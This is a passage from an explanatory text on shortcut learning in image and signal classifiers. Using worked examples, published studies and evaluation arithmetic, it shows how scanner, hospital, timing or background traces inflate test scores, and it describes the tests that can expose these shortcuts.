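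de Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier. For breast and colon cancer, which all five sources supplied, they looked at the neighbours that had led to a wrong answer. If the source made no difference, a fifth of these would come from the same source as the patch in question. For the closest such neighbours in Phikon-v2, the share was over 95%. When that classifier confused the two cancers, it was usually comparing the patch with tissue from the same hospital or supplier.

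Patients at different hospitals also differ in characteristics such as age and disease stage, so a probe that predicts the hospital may partly be relying on differences between patients. Scanning the same specimens on several machines removes this possibility. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) used this method to test five models and found that images generally clustered by scanner rather than by specimen. Numerical tests showed that the scanner also affected UNI, although it had looked like an exception in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings.

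Larger tests have found the same problem. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and others evaluated 20 models and found none that was fully robust to differences between hospitals. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69). This resembles the pattern for exposure in SNAP and has the same weakness as evidence, since larger collections usually come from more places. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) also tested 20 models, using a different measure, and their rankings were similar across three benchmarks. Sensitivity to the hospital therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model.

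### Reading a trace and relying on it

Even if a probe can identify the scanner from an image's embedding, a diagnostic tool that uses the embedding may not depend on the scanner. Suppose the embedding has two numbers, the first depending only on the tissue and the second only on the scanner. A probe can identify the scanner perfectly from the second number, but a tool that gives that number a weight of zero will make the same diagnosis whichever scanner the hospital uses.

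Let d be the change in an image's embedding when only the scanner changes, and let v be the weights of a linear diagnostic tool. The tool's score then changes by v · d. A probe shows that d is detectable, but the effect on the diagnosis also depends on v, which comes from the tool's own training. If most of the cancer images in that training came from one scanner, the tool could lower its training error by giving weight to that scanner's trace in the embedding.

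Recent work on blood cells confirms that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to an encoder's reliability. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found that linear probes could identify the scanner from the embeddings of every encoder it tested, even when comparing cells of a single type. The probes' accuracy had almost no correlation (−0.09) with how much each encoder's performance fell on data from elsewhere. The scanner traces may still have contributed to that fall. The probes did so well on all the encoders that their accuracy varied too little to show much correlation with anything, and the paper attributes the fall partly to differences between scanners.

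Changing the trace while keeping the scene the same, as Ramos and colleagues did with compression and cameras, gives stronger evidence, as does finding the source of individual errors, as de Jong and colleagues did. Models can also lose much of a trace while keeping most of the other information they encode. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training made every model tested more robust to differences between hospitals, with comparatively small changes in how well the embeddings separated the biological classes.

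## When the conditions of capture differ between the classes

According to a story that has circulated among AI researchers for decades, the US Army once trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted every photograph correctly, including those kept out of training, but did no better than guessing on a new batch. Somebody then noticed that the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

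This probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects versions of the story from 1992 onwards, none of which traces back to a first-hand report. The details vary. In a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, the tanks stood in sunshine and the empty woods were under cloud. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. In another version, the photographer took the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, so the network used the shadows to tell them apart. *Detecting Tanks* points out that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend" and gives no source. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year presents it as fact in nearly the same words.

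There was a real tank project. Laveen Kanal recalled in 1991 that he and his colleagues at Philco-Ford had built a system in 1962–63 to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his account nor the paper he published with Neal Randall in 1964 mentions a failure. Their processing also reduced the photographs to something like outlines, which would have removed most of the difference between a bright day and a dull one.

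The weather detail in the story seems to have come from a question at a conference. In an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The essay suggests that people repeated his objection until it was reported as a result, which is plausible, although nobody has shown that the talk was about Kanal's project. The AI Incident Database's *Report 422* lists the story as an incident, although the report consists of the essay that debunks it.

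In a similar story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them. The story leaves out that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the network badly in 2016 to see whether people could spot the fault.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, has described making the same mistake. His project needed photographs of 54 classes of insects, which were stored in vials of alcohol and boxed by class. The students he hired photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and their pattern differed from day to day and therefore from class to class. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most affect the output, showed that it was using the bubbles instead of the insects.

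### How a condition comes to predict the label

Three links explain the insect case:

- label → image (the species changes how the specimen looks)
- conditions → image (the day changes the bubbles)
- conditions – label (the students photographed each species on its own day)

The developers want the model to use the first link. The other two form a second route from the label to the image, through the conditions. Training lowers the average error on the examples, and the error falls whichever route the model uses. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, the bubbles would still have appeared in the pictures, but they would not have predicted the species.

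Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If the label changes the relevant content of an image in the same way under all conditions, then

odds of the label given the image = odds of the label under those conditions × likelihood ratio of the content

The likelihood ratio is how much more often such content appears with the label than without it. A model that fits the training data as well as possible will include both factors, so its predictions will depend on the capture conditions whenever the label is more common under some conditions than others.

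Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays to a training set. At hospital A, 40% of the X-rays show pneumonia, and at hospital B, 2% do. The odds of pneumonia are about 33 times higher at A (400 to 600) than at B (20 to 980). For an X-ray in which the lungs give no evidence either way, the best-fitting model would assign a 40% chance of pneumonia if the X-ray came from A and 2% if it came from B.

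Researchers often measure such a model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen film with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen film without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A rule could ignore the lungs and give every film from hospital A the same high score and every film from hospital B the same low one. Pairing each of the 420 films with pneumonia with each of the 1,580 without gives 663,600 pairs. The rule ranks 392,000 of them correctly, because the film with pneumonia is from A and the other is from B. It ranks 12,000 wrongly, because the film with pneumonia is from B and the other is from A. The remaining 259,600 pairs are ties because both films come from the same hospital.

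AUC = (392,000 + 259,600/2) / 663,600 = 0.79

Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The rule would not help a doctor at hospital A tell which of her patients have pneumonia.

The conditions of capture can also inflate the score of a model with some real skill. If a model ranks 75% of the pairs within each hospital correctly and places every film from A above every film from B, its pooled AUC is 0.88. A reader who sees only that figure would think the model reads lungs much better than it does.

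### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The imaginary hospitals resemble two real ones. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on new X-rays from both and on 3,807 X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

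A network trained on films from Mount Sinai and NIH scored an AUC of 0.931 on new films pooled from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on the NIH films. Ranking the pooled films only by hospital, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

These figures allow a rough check of what produced the pooled score of 0.931. About three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test compare a film from one hospital with a film from the other. To reach 0.931, the network must have ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, and the rule based on hospital alone also ranks about 98% of them correctly. Sorting the films by hospital and then applying the network's more modest skill within each hospital would therefore produce almost exactly the same pooled score. The network may not have worked that way, but the pooled score is no evidence of any greater skill.

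A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the films from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the film to mark the patient's left or right side. The token was not essential, because when the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

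To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new films from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
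| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals' films. As the rates became more unequal, it did better on its own hospitals' films but no better in Indiana, which is strong evidence that the imbalance inflated the scores at its own hospitals. The Indiana scores also fell as the imbalance grew, but they rest on only 39 cases of pneumonia, so their margins of error are wide and overlap. The network trained on all the available films from the two hospitals with unequal rates had the highest Indiana score in the study, 0.815. It was trained on far more films than the networks in the table, which may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut.

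Training on data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. A network could identify the department for all 6,254 test films. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%), so knowing which machine took a film could help predict the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the reversed films only when they looked through the images.

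Some of the gap between the hospitals came from labelling. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's films counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals used. Such rules are part of how the data is collected, and a network can learn to recognize from a film's appearance which rule produced its label.

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek and Erion, 2020) examines another such clue, the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand, and from front to back in those too ill to leave their beds. A pneumonia network trained so that its output did not depend on the direction performed better on X-rays from outside hospitals than one trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that ordinary networks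 had used the direction as a sign of illness.

### COVID-19 films from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, developers had many old chest films from healthy people and patients with other diseases, but few from patients with COVID-19. Several teams combined one source of only positive films with another of only negative films. In the two-hospital example, this would mean pneumonia rates of 100% and 0%, and a rule based on the source alone would score a perfect AUC of 1.

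DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 COVID-positive chest X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their negative X-rays came from the 112,120 in the NIH collection. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

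DeGrave and colleagues altered films to find out which features mattered. Replacing the left–right marker with one typical of the positive source raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the film also raised the odds, because patients in the two sources were positioned differently.

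They also considered other reasons why the networks might have failed in Spain. Published films probably show unusually clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient with normal lungs can test positive. But the gap persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Simpler networks did no better.

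Collecting both classes in one region did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish films also did well on new films of the same kind and badly on the other dataset. The Spanish negatives came from one hospital, while the positives came from several hospitals and a different period, so the conditions still differed between the classes.

*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) used films from a single institution. Its COVID-19 network scored an AUC of 0.76 on patients from the original collection and 0.67 on a second collection from the same institution. The second collection ran eleven months longer, so the patients and the disease may have changed as well as the imaging, and the drop alone does not show that the network relied on a shortcut. Still, the modest score of 0.76 is probably closer to what networks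 could get from the lungs than the very high scores of the early studies were.

The problem also occurs in tissue images and speech recordings. In 2025, de Jong and colleagues found that current models for tissue images often rated patches as similar because they came from the same hospital. If cancer rates differ between the hospitals that supply a training set, a diagnostic tool built on such a model can easily base its predictions partly on the hospital. Background noise can have the same effect in speech data. In 2015, Bock and Shamir found that a classifier could tell accents apart better than chance from a second of silence at the start of each recording.

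### Brain recordings made in blocks

Classes can differ in when they were recorded, even when one instrument records everything in one room. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In a 2017 study, Spampinato and colleagues recorded EEG from six people as they looked at 2,000 pictures from 40 classes, and trained a network to identify the class of picture being viewed from half a second of the recording. The network was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

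Participants in the experiment saw each class in a single block of 50 pictures over 25 seconds, followed by a ten-second pause. EEG signals drift slowly, so recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. The test recordings came from the same blocks as the training ones, so a network could predict the class by identifying the block.

In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the classes mixed in random order, and accuracy fell to chance. They then gave these mixed recordings false labels based on when each picture had appeared rather than what it showed, and accuracy rose to the level of the original study. They also found that a single instant of EEG from the original data was enough for high accuracy, which would be odd if the network relied on how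 the brain's response to a picture unfolds over time.

*Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends the original design, arguing that the drift lasts seconds rather than minutes and that rapid switching between classes suppresses the brain signals a classifier needs. Its version of the false-label test inflated accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

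The objection to rapid switching is reasonable, because a classifier might fail on mixed pictures if the signal is unclear. But Li and colleagues also tested the block design by recording the same person in separate sessions, training on one session and testing on another in which the blocks came in a different order. Accuracy was again no better than chance, and rapid switching could not have weakened the signal because the pictures still appeared in blocks. The defence would need to explain this result, and a smaller figure for the false-label test does not explain it.

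Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues again randomised the order in a later paper, *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, and concluded that there are strong limits on how well anyone can identify objects from EEG. The 82.9% figure is not evidence that pictures can be recognised from brain activity, though this may still be possible to some degree.

### Animals at new camera locations

Ecologists count wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves. All the pictures from one camera have nearly the same background, and each location has its own mix of species. A neural network trained on these pictures can therefore learn to predict a coyote from a particular rock in the background.

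In 2018, Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained networks on camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest, then tested them on new pictures from the training locations and from other locations. The error rate was roughly twice as high at the other locations, even when the pictures were cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background. Background shortcuts are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. New locations also bring unfamiliar distances, angles and lighting, which is again a problem of coverage.

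### Galaxies from different parts of the sky

Astronomers use neural networks to sort millions of galaxies into spirals, which have arms, and ellipticals, which are smooth. On the largest scales they expect the same mix in every direction, so a real difference between two halves of the sky would be an important discovery. *Systematic biases when using deep neural networks for annotating large catalogs* (Dhar and Shamir, 2022) tested whether the choice of training galaxies could create a false difference.

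The images came from two sky surveys, Pan-STARRS and SDSS. The networks were trained on spirals from one region and ellipticals from another. Half the test galaxies in every region were spirals. The table gives the share of test galaxies that the networks classified as spirals.

| Test region | Training spirals from this region, ellipticals from the other | Training ellipticals from this region, spirals from the other |
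|---|---|---|
| Pan-STARRS, region 1 | 49.0% | 49.1% |
| Pan-STARRS, region 2 | 50.9% | 48.4% |
| SDSS, region A | 54.4% | 42.9% |
| SDSS, region B | 50.2% | 50.4% |

If the networks used something about the region itself, the left-hand figure should be higher in each row. It is much higher in SDSS region A and somewhat higher in Pan-STARRS region 2, but practically the same in the other two. The results are more consistent when the regions are compared for each network, as all four networks found more spirals in the region that had supplied their training spirals, by between 0.6 and 7.3 percentage points. When Dhar and Shamir used two neighbouring regions of Pan-STARRS, swapping the training classes changed the share by 0.9 points, compared with 2.5 points for regions on opposite sides of the sky.

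The effect is probably real, but Dhar and Shamir overstate how firmly they have established it. They mainly compare a network trained entirely on region 1, which classified 7,394 galaxies there as spirals, with one trained on spirals from region 1 and ellipticals from region 2, which classified 7,843 as spirals. They calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, but the calculation covers only chance in the test galaxies, not the variation between training runs. They repeated the mixed training 100 times with new random splits of the galaxies, but they report only one run of the network trained on region 1 alone, and that run might have been unusual. The labels also came from earlier automatic catalogues, whose errors may vary across the sky.

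Dhar and Shamir could not identify the clue, but they suggest the atmosphere on the night, the temperature of the camera's sensor and the background of stars as possibilities. SDSS region A has twice as many stars as region B, which may explain why the effect is largest there, but the two Pan-STARRS regions have similar numbers of stars and galaxies. An unidentified clue is hard to correct for, but astronomers can avoid the problem by taking both classes from the same regions in the same proportions.

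### Why networks take the shortcut, and when they do not

One reason is that the condition is often the more reliable clue in the training data. Suppose two classes are equally common, the relevant content points to the right class 80% of the time, and the condition does so 95% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the odds in favour of the condition are (0.95/0.05) / (0.80/0.20), or 4.75 to 1, so the best guess on the training data is always to follow the condition. In use, where the condition is no longer related to the class, that guess is right 50% of the time, while following the content alone would be right 80% of the time.

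If the content were right 97% of the time, the best guess would always follow it instead. The shortcut would then not harm the classifier's decisions, though it would still distort its confidence in them. This is one reason shortcuts are more dangerous in hard tasks, such as reading faint shadows on a lung, than in easy ones, such as telling cats from lorries. Zech and colleagues note that developers often shrink chest films to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes some signs of disease and makes the remaining clues relatively more useful to the model.

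The condition may also be easier to learn than the disease. A metal token has the same shape in every film from a hospital, whereas pneumonia can appear in many places and forms. With the standard loss function for classifiers, each example changes the weight on a feature in proportion to the gap between the label and the predicted probability. At the start of training, the network might predict 0.5 for a positive film, a gap of 0.5. Once it has learned the token and predicts 0.99, the gap is 0.01, and the film changes the weights on the lungs only a fiftieth as much. The network may therefore never learn much about the lungs, even though it could use both the token and the lungs.

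Networks usually learn both real differences between the classes and differences in how the images were captured. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks to alter negative chest X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and these networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and edges of the images. The classifiers could therefore have used real signs of disease too.

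*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network would be unlikely to make the tank detector's mistake. Developers commonly even out the brightness of their pictures, or vary it at random during training, so that brightness is no longer a useful clue. They also tend to start from a network that has already learned about edges and shapes from a million varied photographs. When the data includes many classes and many photographers, a network can't rely on any single shortcut for long. The essay concludes that dataset bias is real but that the story exaggerates it. It cites a 2011 test in which a car classifier was still far from useless on another dataset, though its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%.

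This is convincing for brightness and for large collections from many sources, but less so for medicine, where a training set may come from two hospitals and the clue may be a marker with distinct edges and shape. Zech and colleagues and DeGrave and colleagues both started from networks trained on ImageNet, as the essay recommends, and their networks still learned the shortcuts. The balanced training set in the pneumonia study seems to have offered better protection. The hospitals' films looked as different as before, but the hospital no longer predicted pneumonia, so identifying it did not help the network fit the training data.

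### When context is legitimate evidence

People use context too. A radiologist who knows that an X-ray comes from an intensive care unit will expect more disease, and someone who sees a blur against the sky will guess that it is an aeroplane rather than a horse. A model that ignored all context would be less accurate wherever context reliably indicates the class.

The same essay applies this argument to skin cancer. Dermatologists tend to measure the lesions that worry them, and the developers of one classifier found that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another classifier gave higher scores to lesions that doctors had highlighted in purple ink. The ruler and the ink both indicate that an expert was concerned, and the essay points out that using them might improve the diagnosis of real patients.

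A condition of capture, such as a ruler in the photograph, helps a classifier only if its association with the label holds under the target conditions. The ruler remains informative in a clinic where dermatologists continue to measure suspicious lesions. It does not in a phone app for people who photograph their own moles, because they may use a ruler whether they are worried or just curious. The association could also disappear in the clinic if dermatologists began to rely on the classifier to decide which lesions to measure.

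The two-hospital model would fail this test at most other hospitals. Suppose a third hospital buys the same equipment as hospital A but finds pneumonia on only 10% of its films. The model would treat these films as hospital A's and report a 40% chance of pneumonia for an ambiguous film, when the correct figure is 10%. Even at hospital A, where 40% is correct, the hospital's identity cannot help a doctor tell which of two patients is more likely to have pneumonia, because it is the same for both.

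An association can also hold at every hospital and still fail for patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air around it, so films of collapsed lungs often include a drain. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that classifiers for the condition did worse on two large collections of chest films once the researchers left out the films with drains. A drain is a reliable sign of a collapsed lung almost anywhere, but it appears only after a doctor has diagnosed the condition. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier that relies on the drain could miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain.

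## Why ordinary test scores miss the problem, and which tests find it

A classifier that recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drains used to treat them will also score well on new films from the same hospital, because those films show drains too. Developers normally test a model on examples set aside at random before training. This is a same-regime test, since the test data come from the same collection regime as the training data. It can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it can't show how well the model will work on data collected under a different regime.

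### Two curves that agree by day

At the weather station, the true temperature at hour h is 15 + 6 cos(2π(h − 14)/24) °C. Suppose the observer who reads his thermometer only between 08:00 and 20:00 fits a parabola to his readings:

temperature = 21 − 6((h − 14)/6)²

Between those hours, the parabola stays within 0.34 °C of the true curve.

| Time | True temperature | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C |
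| 11:00 | 19.2 °C | 19.5 °C |
| 14:00 | 21.0 °C | 21.0 °C |
| 20:00 | 15.0 °C | 15.0 °C |
| 23:00 | 10.8 °C | 7.5 °C |
| 02:00 | 9.0 °C | −3.0 °C |

A test on new daytime readings would give the parabola an excellent score, although it is 12 °C wrong at 02:00. With enough precise readings, the observer could detect the parabola's small daytime errors, but other wrong curves make no daytime errors. For example, a curve could match the true temperature exactly from 08:00 to 20:00 and stay at 40 °C, or any other value, all night. Models that score equally on a same-regime test can therefore differ by any amount outside that regime.

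A single reading at 02:00 would expose both wrong curves. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally defines this idea as the smallest stress test that can distinguish two candidate models.

Accuracy under untested conditions must lie between 0 and 100%, so a test score still limits how high or low the overall accuracy in use can be. If a is the accuracy under the tested conditions, and a share q of the images in use come from untested ones, the overall accuracy lies between (1 − q)a and (1 − q)a + q. For a detector tested only by day, with 95% accuracy, the overall accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 96% if a quarter of its images in use are taken at night. A larger daytime test would measure the 95% more precisely, but the range would still be 25 points wide.

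### Underspecification

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on the usual ImageNet test, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, which use altered or unfamiliar pictures. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also scored about the same on the ordinary test but differed on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

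D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data collected under the same conditions as the training data. Developers then get one of these models by chance. The solar-power networks whose clear-sky errors changed from one training run to the next probably had the same problem.

Later work has found the same problem in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) further trained an existing speech model on 460 hours of clear audiobook recordings, six times with different random seeds. The share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The best version on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice. That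 would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence that a good score predicts poor results elsewhere. But the audiobook score was clearly no help in choosing between the versions.

Some extra spread is expected on harder recordings because they produce more errors. But the standard deviation between versions also grew relative to the average error rate, from 1.1% on clear audiobooks to 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice, so difficulty seems to explain only part of the increase.

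Ginjala and colleagues also enlarged a test of different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. This made the margin of sampling error for the gap between accents nine times smaller but hardly changed the spread between versions. More training data of the same kind did not help either. When they went from 100 to 460 hours of clear speech, the spread grew by 37%. Adding 500 hours of more varied recordings reduced the seed's effect on most measures, although the extra quantity, the variety or both could be responsible.

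Differences between training runs also affect comparisons of methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons in medical imaging in which each method's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Their formula for the error of a difference between two methods is

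error² = sampling error² + δ₁² + δ₂²

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the standard deviations between runs. Only the sampling error shrinks as the test set grows. The other two terms leave a typical error of 1.4 points, so a method that leads by one point would really be the worse one about 24% of the time, even with an unlimited test set.

Sanchez and colleagues took their one-point figure from studies with only a few hundred cases, and they expect less variation with more data. The extra terms also matter more to a researcher choosing a training method than to a hospital that has already tested the network it will use. The hospital has a larger worry, because all its test films came from its old scanner.

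### Built-in assumptions

Built-in assumptions limit what real models do outside their data, and some of these assumptions work very well. A network that has learned the outline of a car will often recognise one at dusk, and nobody expects a detector to behave like the curve that jumps to 40 °C at sunset.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares two networks on a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. One is an ordinary network, and the other is designed so that turning the scene always turns the output by the same angle. In five training runs, the ordinary network's error grew by 4.5 to 15.2 degrees when the block had an orientation missing from the training data. The other network's error never grew by more than 0.3 degrees.

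That assumption suits the task because pushing a block works the same way in every direction. In a network that reads handwriting, it would make a 6 hard to tell from a 9. The parabola also has a built-in assumption, that temperature falls faster and faster away from 14:00. On daytime data, it looks as good as the correct assumption of a 24-hour cycle. Scores on data collected under the training conditions cannot verify the block-pushing network's assumption or the parabola's. The evidence for the block-pushing network came from testing it at new orientations.

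### Testing on a condition left out of training

A held-out-condition test keeps all data from one site, season, instrument or kind of lighting out of training and uses it for testing. Developers with data from several hospitals can hold out each in turn. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to grade breast density on mammograms from one model of scanner, then tested them on three others. Scores fell by considerably different amounts on different scanners, so a test on any one of them would not have reliably predicted the results on the rest.

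The researchers also trained pneumonia networks on chest X-rays from one of two makes of scanner. Networks that had not been trained on Philips films did substantially worse on them than on films from their own make. But networks trained on Philips films scored higher on the other make's films, even though the researchers had matched the two sets for patient age and the share of pneumonia cases. The other make's films were probably easier to read. A model's score on a new condition therefore reflects both the difficulty of that condition and the model's lack of training on it.

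The test condition may also be less new to the network than it looks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the field's standard definition requires an unseen test condition but does not address networks already trained on other pictures. If a developer leaves night images out of a driving dataset but starts from a network trained on a large web collection, the network may already have learned something from night scenes in that collection.

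Repeatedly using the test to choose between models also inflates the reported score. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on data from an unseen hospital. Every version would score 70% if the test were large enough, but the actual scores vary around 70% with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 20 will score about 74% on average, so if the developer picks that version and reports its score, about four of the points are due to chance.

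*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for unseen conditions with ordinary training on seven groups of datasets, using the same rules for selecting models throughout. Ordinary training did as well as the special methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes much of the earlier reported progress to inconsistent evaluation. It also notes that methods that excel on artificial changes still leave large performance gaps on natural ones, such as new hospitals or regions.

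### Training and testing on every pair of conditions

A crossed design separates difficulty from lack of training. Developers train one model on each condition and test every model on all of them, as in the experiments with day and night detectors. Let s(A, B) be the score of a model trained on condition A and tested on condition B. The average benefit of matching the training to the test is

½ [s(A, A) − s(B, A) + s(B, B) − s(A, B)]

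In Stricker and colleagues' satellite experiment, one model tuned on clear pictures scored 28.1 points lower on cloudy pictures than on clear ones. Comparing it with a version tuned on cloudy pictures, on the same test pictures, cancels out the difficulty of those pictures. The clear-tuned version scored 4.3 points higher than the cloudy-tuned one on clear pictures and 21.0 points lower on cloudy ones, so matching the tuning pictures to the test pictures improved scores by 12.7 points on average. Much of the rest of the 28.1-point drop came from clouds making the task harder.

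The work grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions require ten training runs and 100 scores, and each condition needs enough labelled data for both training and testing. A crossed test can also miss a shortcut that all its conditions share. If two hospitals X-ray collapsed lungs after inserting a drain, a network trained at either one may do well at the other by detecting the drains.

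### Splitting by place and time

When records come in sequences, developers should put each sequence entirely in either the training set or the test set. If a developer instead tests on a random 20% of the frames from a dataset of long drives, a test frame in the middle of a drive has only a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of having both neighbouring frames in the test set too. The other 96% of these frames have a nearly identical neighbour in the training data, so a model can score well by memorising the street. Splitting by drive removes these neighbours from the training data, and splitting by city also removes other drives down the same street.

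The brain recordings described earlier are an extreme case, since accuracy fell to chance once the training and test recordings came from separate sessions.

Satellite images have the same problem with nearby locations, because neighbouring fields usually share soil, weather and crop. Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, warn that this similarity can inflate accuracy when nearby samples are divided between the training and test sets. They audited 152 papers on reusable satellite-image models and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported the same kind of result for the same model. In 47 of these, the figures differed by five points or more. Different training and test splits are one possible reason, but Corley and colleagues could not establish the cause of each disagreement.

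A split by place can be too strict. If a farmer has labelled scattered points across a valley and wants a map of the fields between them, a random split of the points is close to the real task. A model meant for use in another country should be tested on a country it wasn't trained on. Splitting by place also doesn't test the effect of conditions shared by the whole collection, such as the satellite's mid-morning passes.

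### Removing what the model should need

Researchers can check for shortcuts by removing the relevant part of every image and training a classifier on what is left. For chest X-rays, this means blacking out the lungs. If the classifier can still predict pneumonia from the shoulders and the edges of the image, the label is probably correlated with how the X-rays were collected.

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the centre of each picture in nine image collections. They trained a classifier on these patches, which were too small for a person to recognise the object.

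| Collection | Accuracy by guessing | Accuracy from patches |
|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 1% | 70.6% |
| COIL-20 | 5% | 81.1% |
| NEC Animals | 1.7% | 33.7% |
| Fifteen Scenes | 6.7% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 0.69% |
| PASCAL | 5.3% | 7.6% |

The classifier did better than guessing on every collection, and by the widest margin on the three that researchers had photographed in controlled surroundings. Uniform lighting and backgrounds make a collection look carefully made, but they also leave consistent traces in the images that differ from class to class.

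The COIL figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because each class is a single object photographed from many angles. A patch from the middle of a red cup is red in both training and test images, and that color is a real property of the cup. The backgrounds in NEC Animals provide better evidence. Patches from the bottom right corner, which showed no part of the object, still gave about 34% accuracy, and larger corner pieces of 200 by 200 pixels gave 45.5%.

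Model and Shamir then combined content removal with a crossed design. They trained classifiers to tell cars from animals using patches from one of four collections, and tested them on patches from all four. Accuracy was 63% to 73% within a collection, but 48% to 52% across collections, no better than guessing. The classifiers had therefore learned something specific to each collection rather than a general difference between cars and animals. Model and Shamir also cite an earlier microscopy experiment in which removing the cells from the images left the results much the same.

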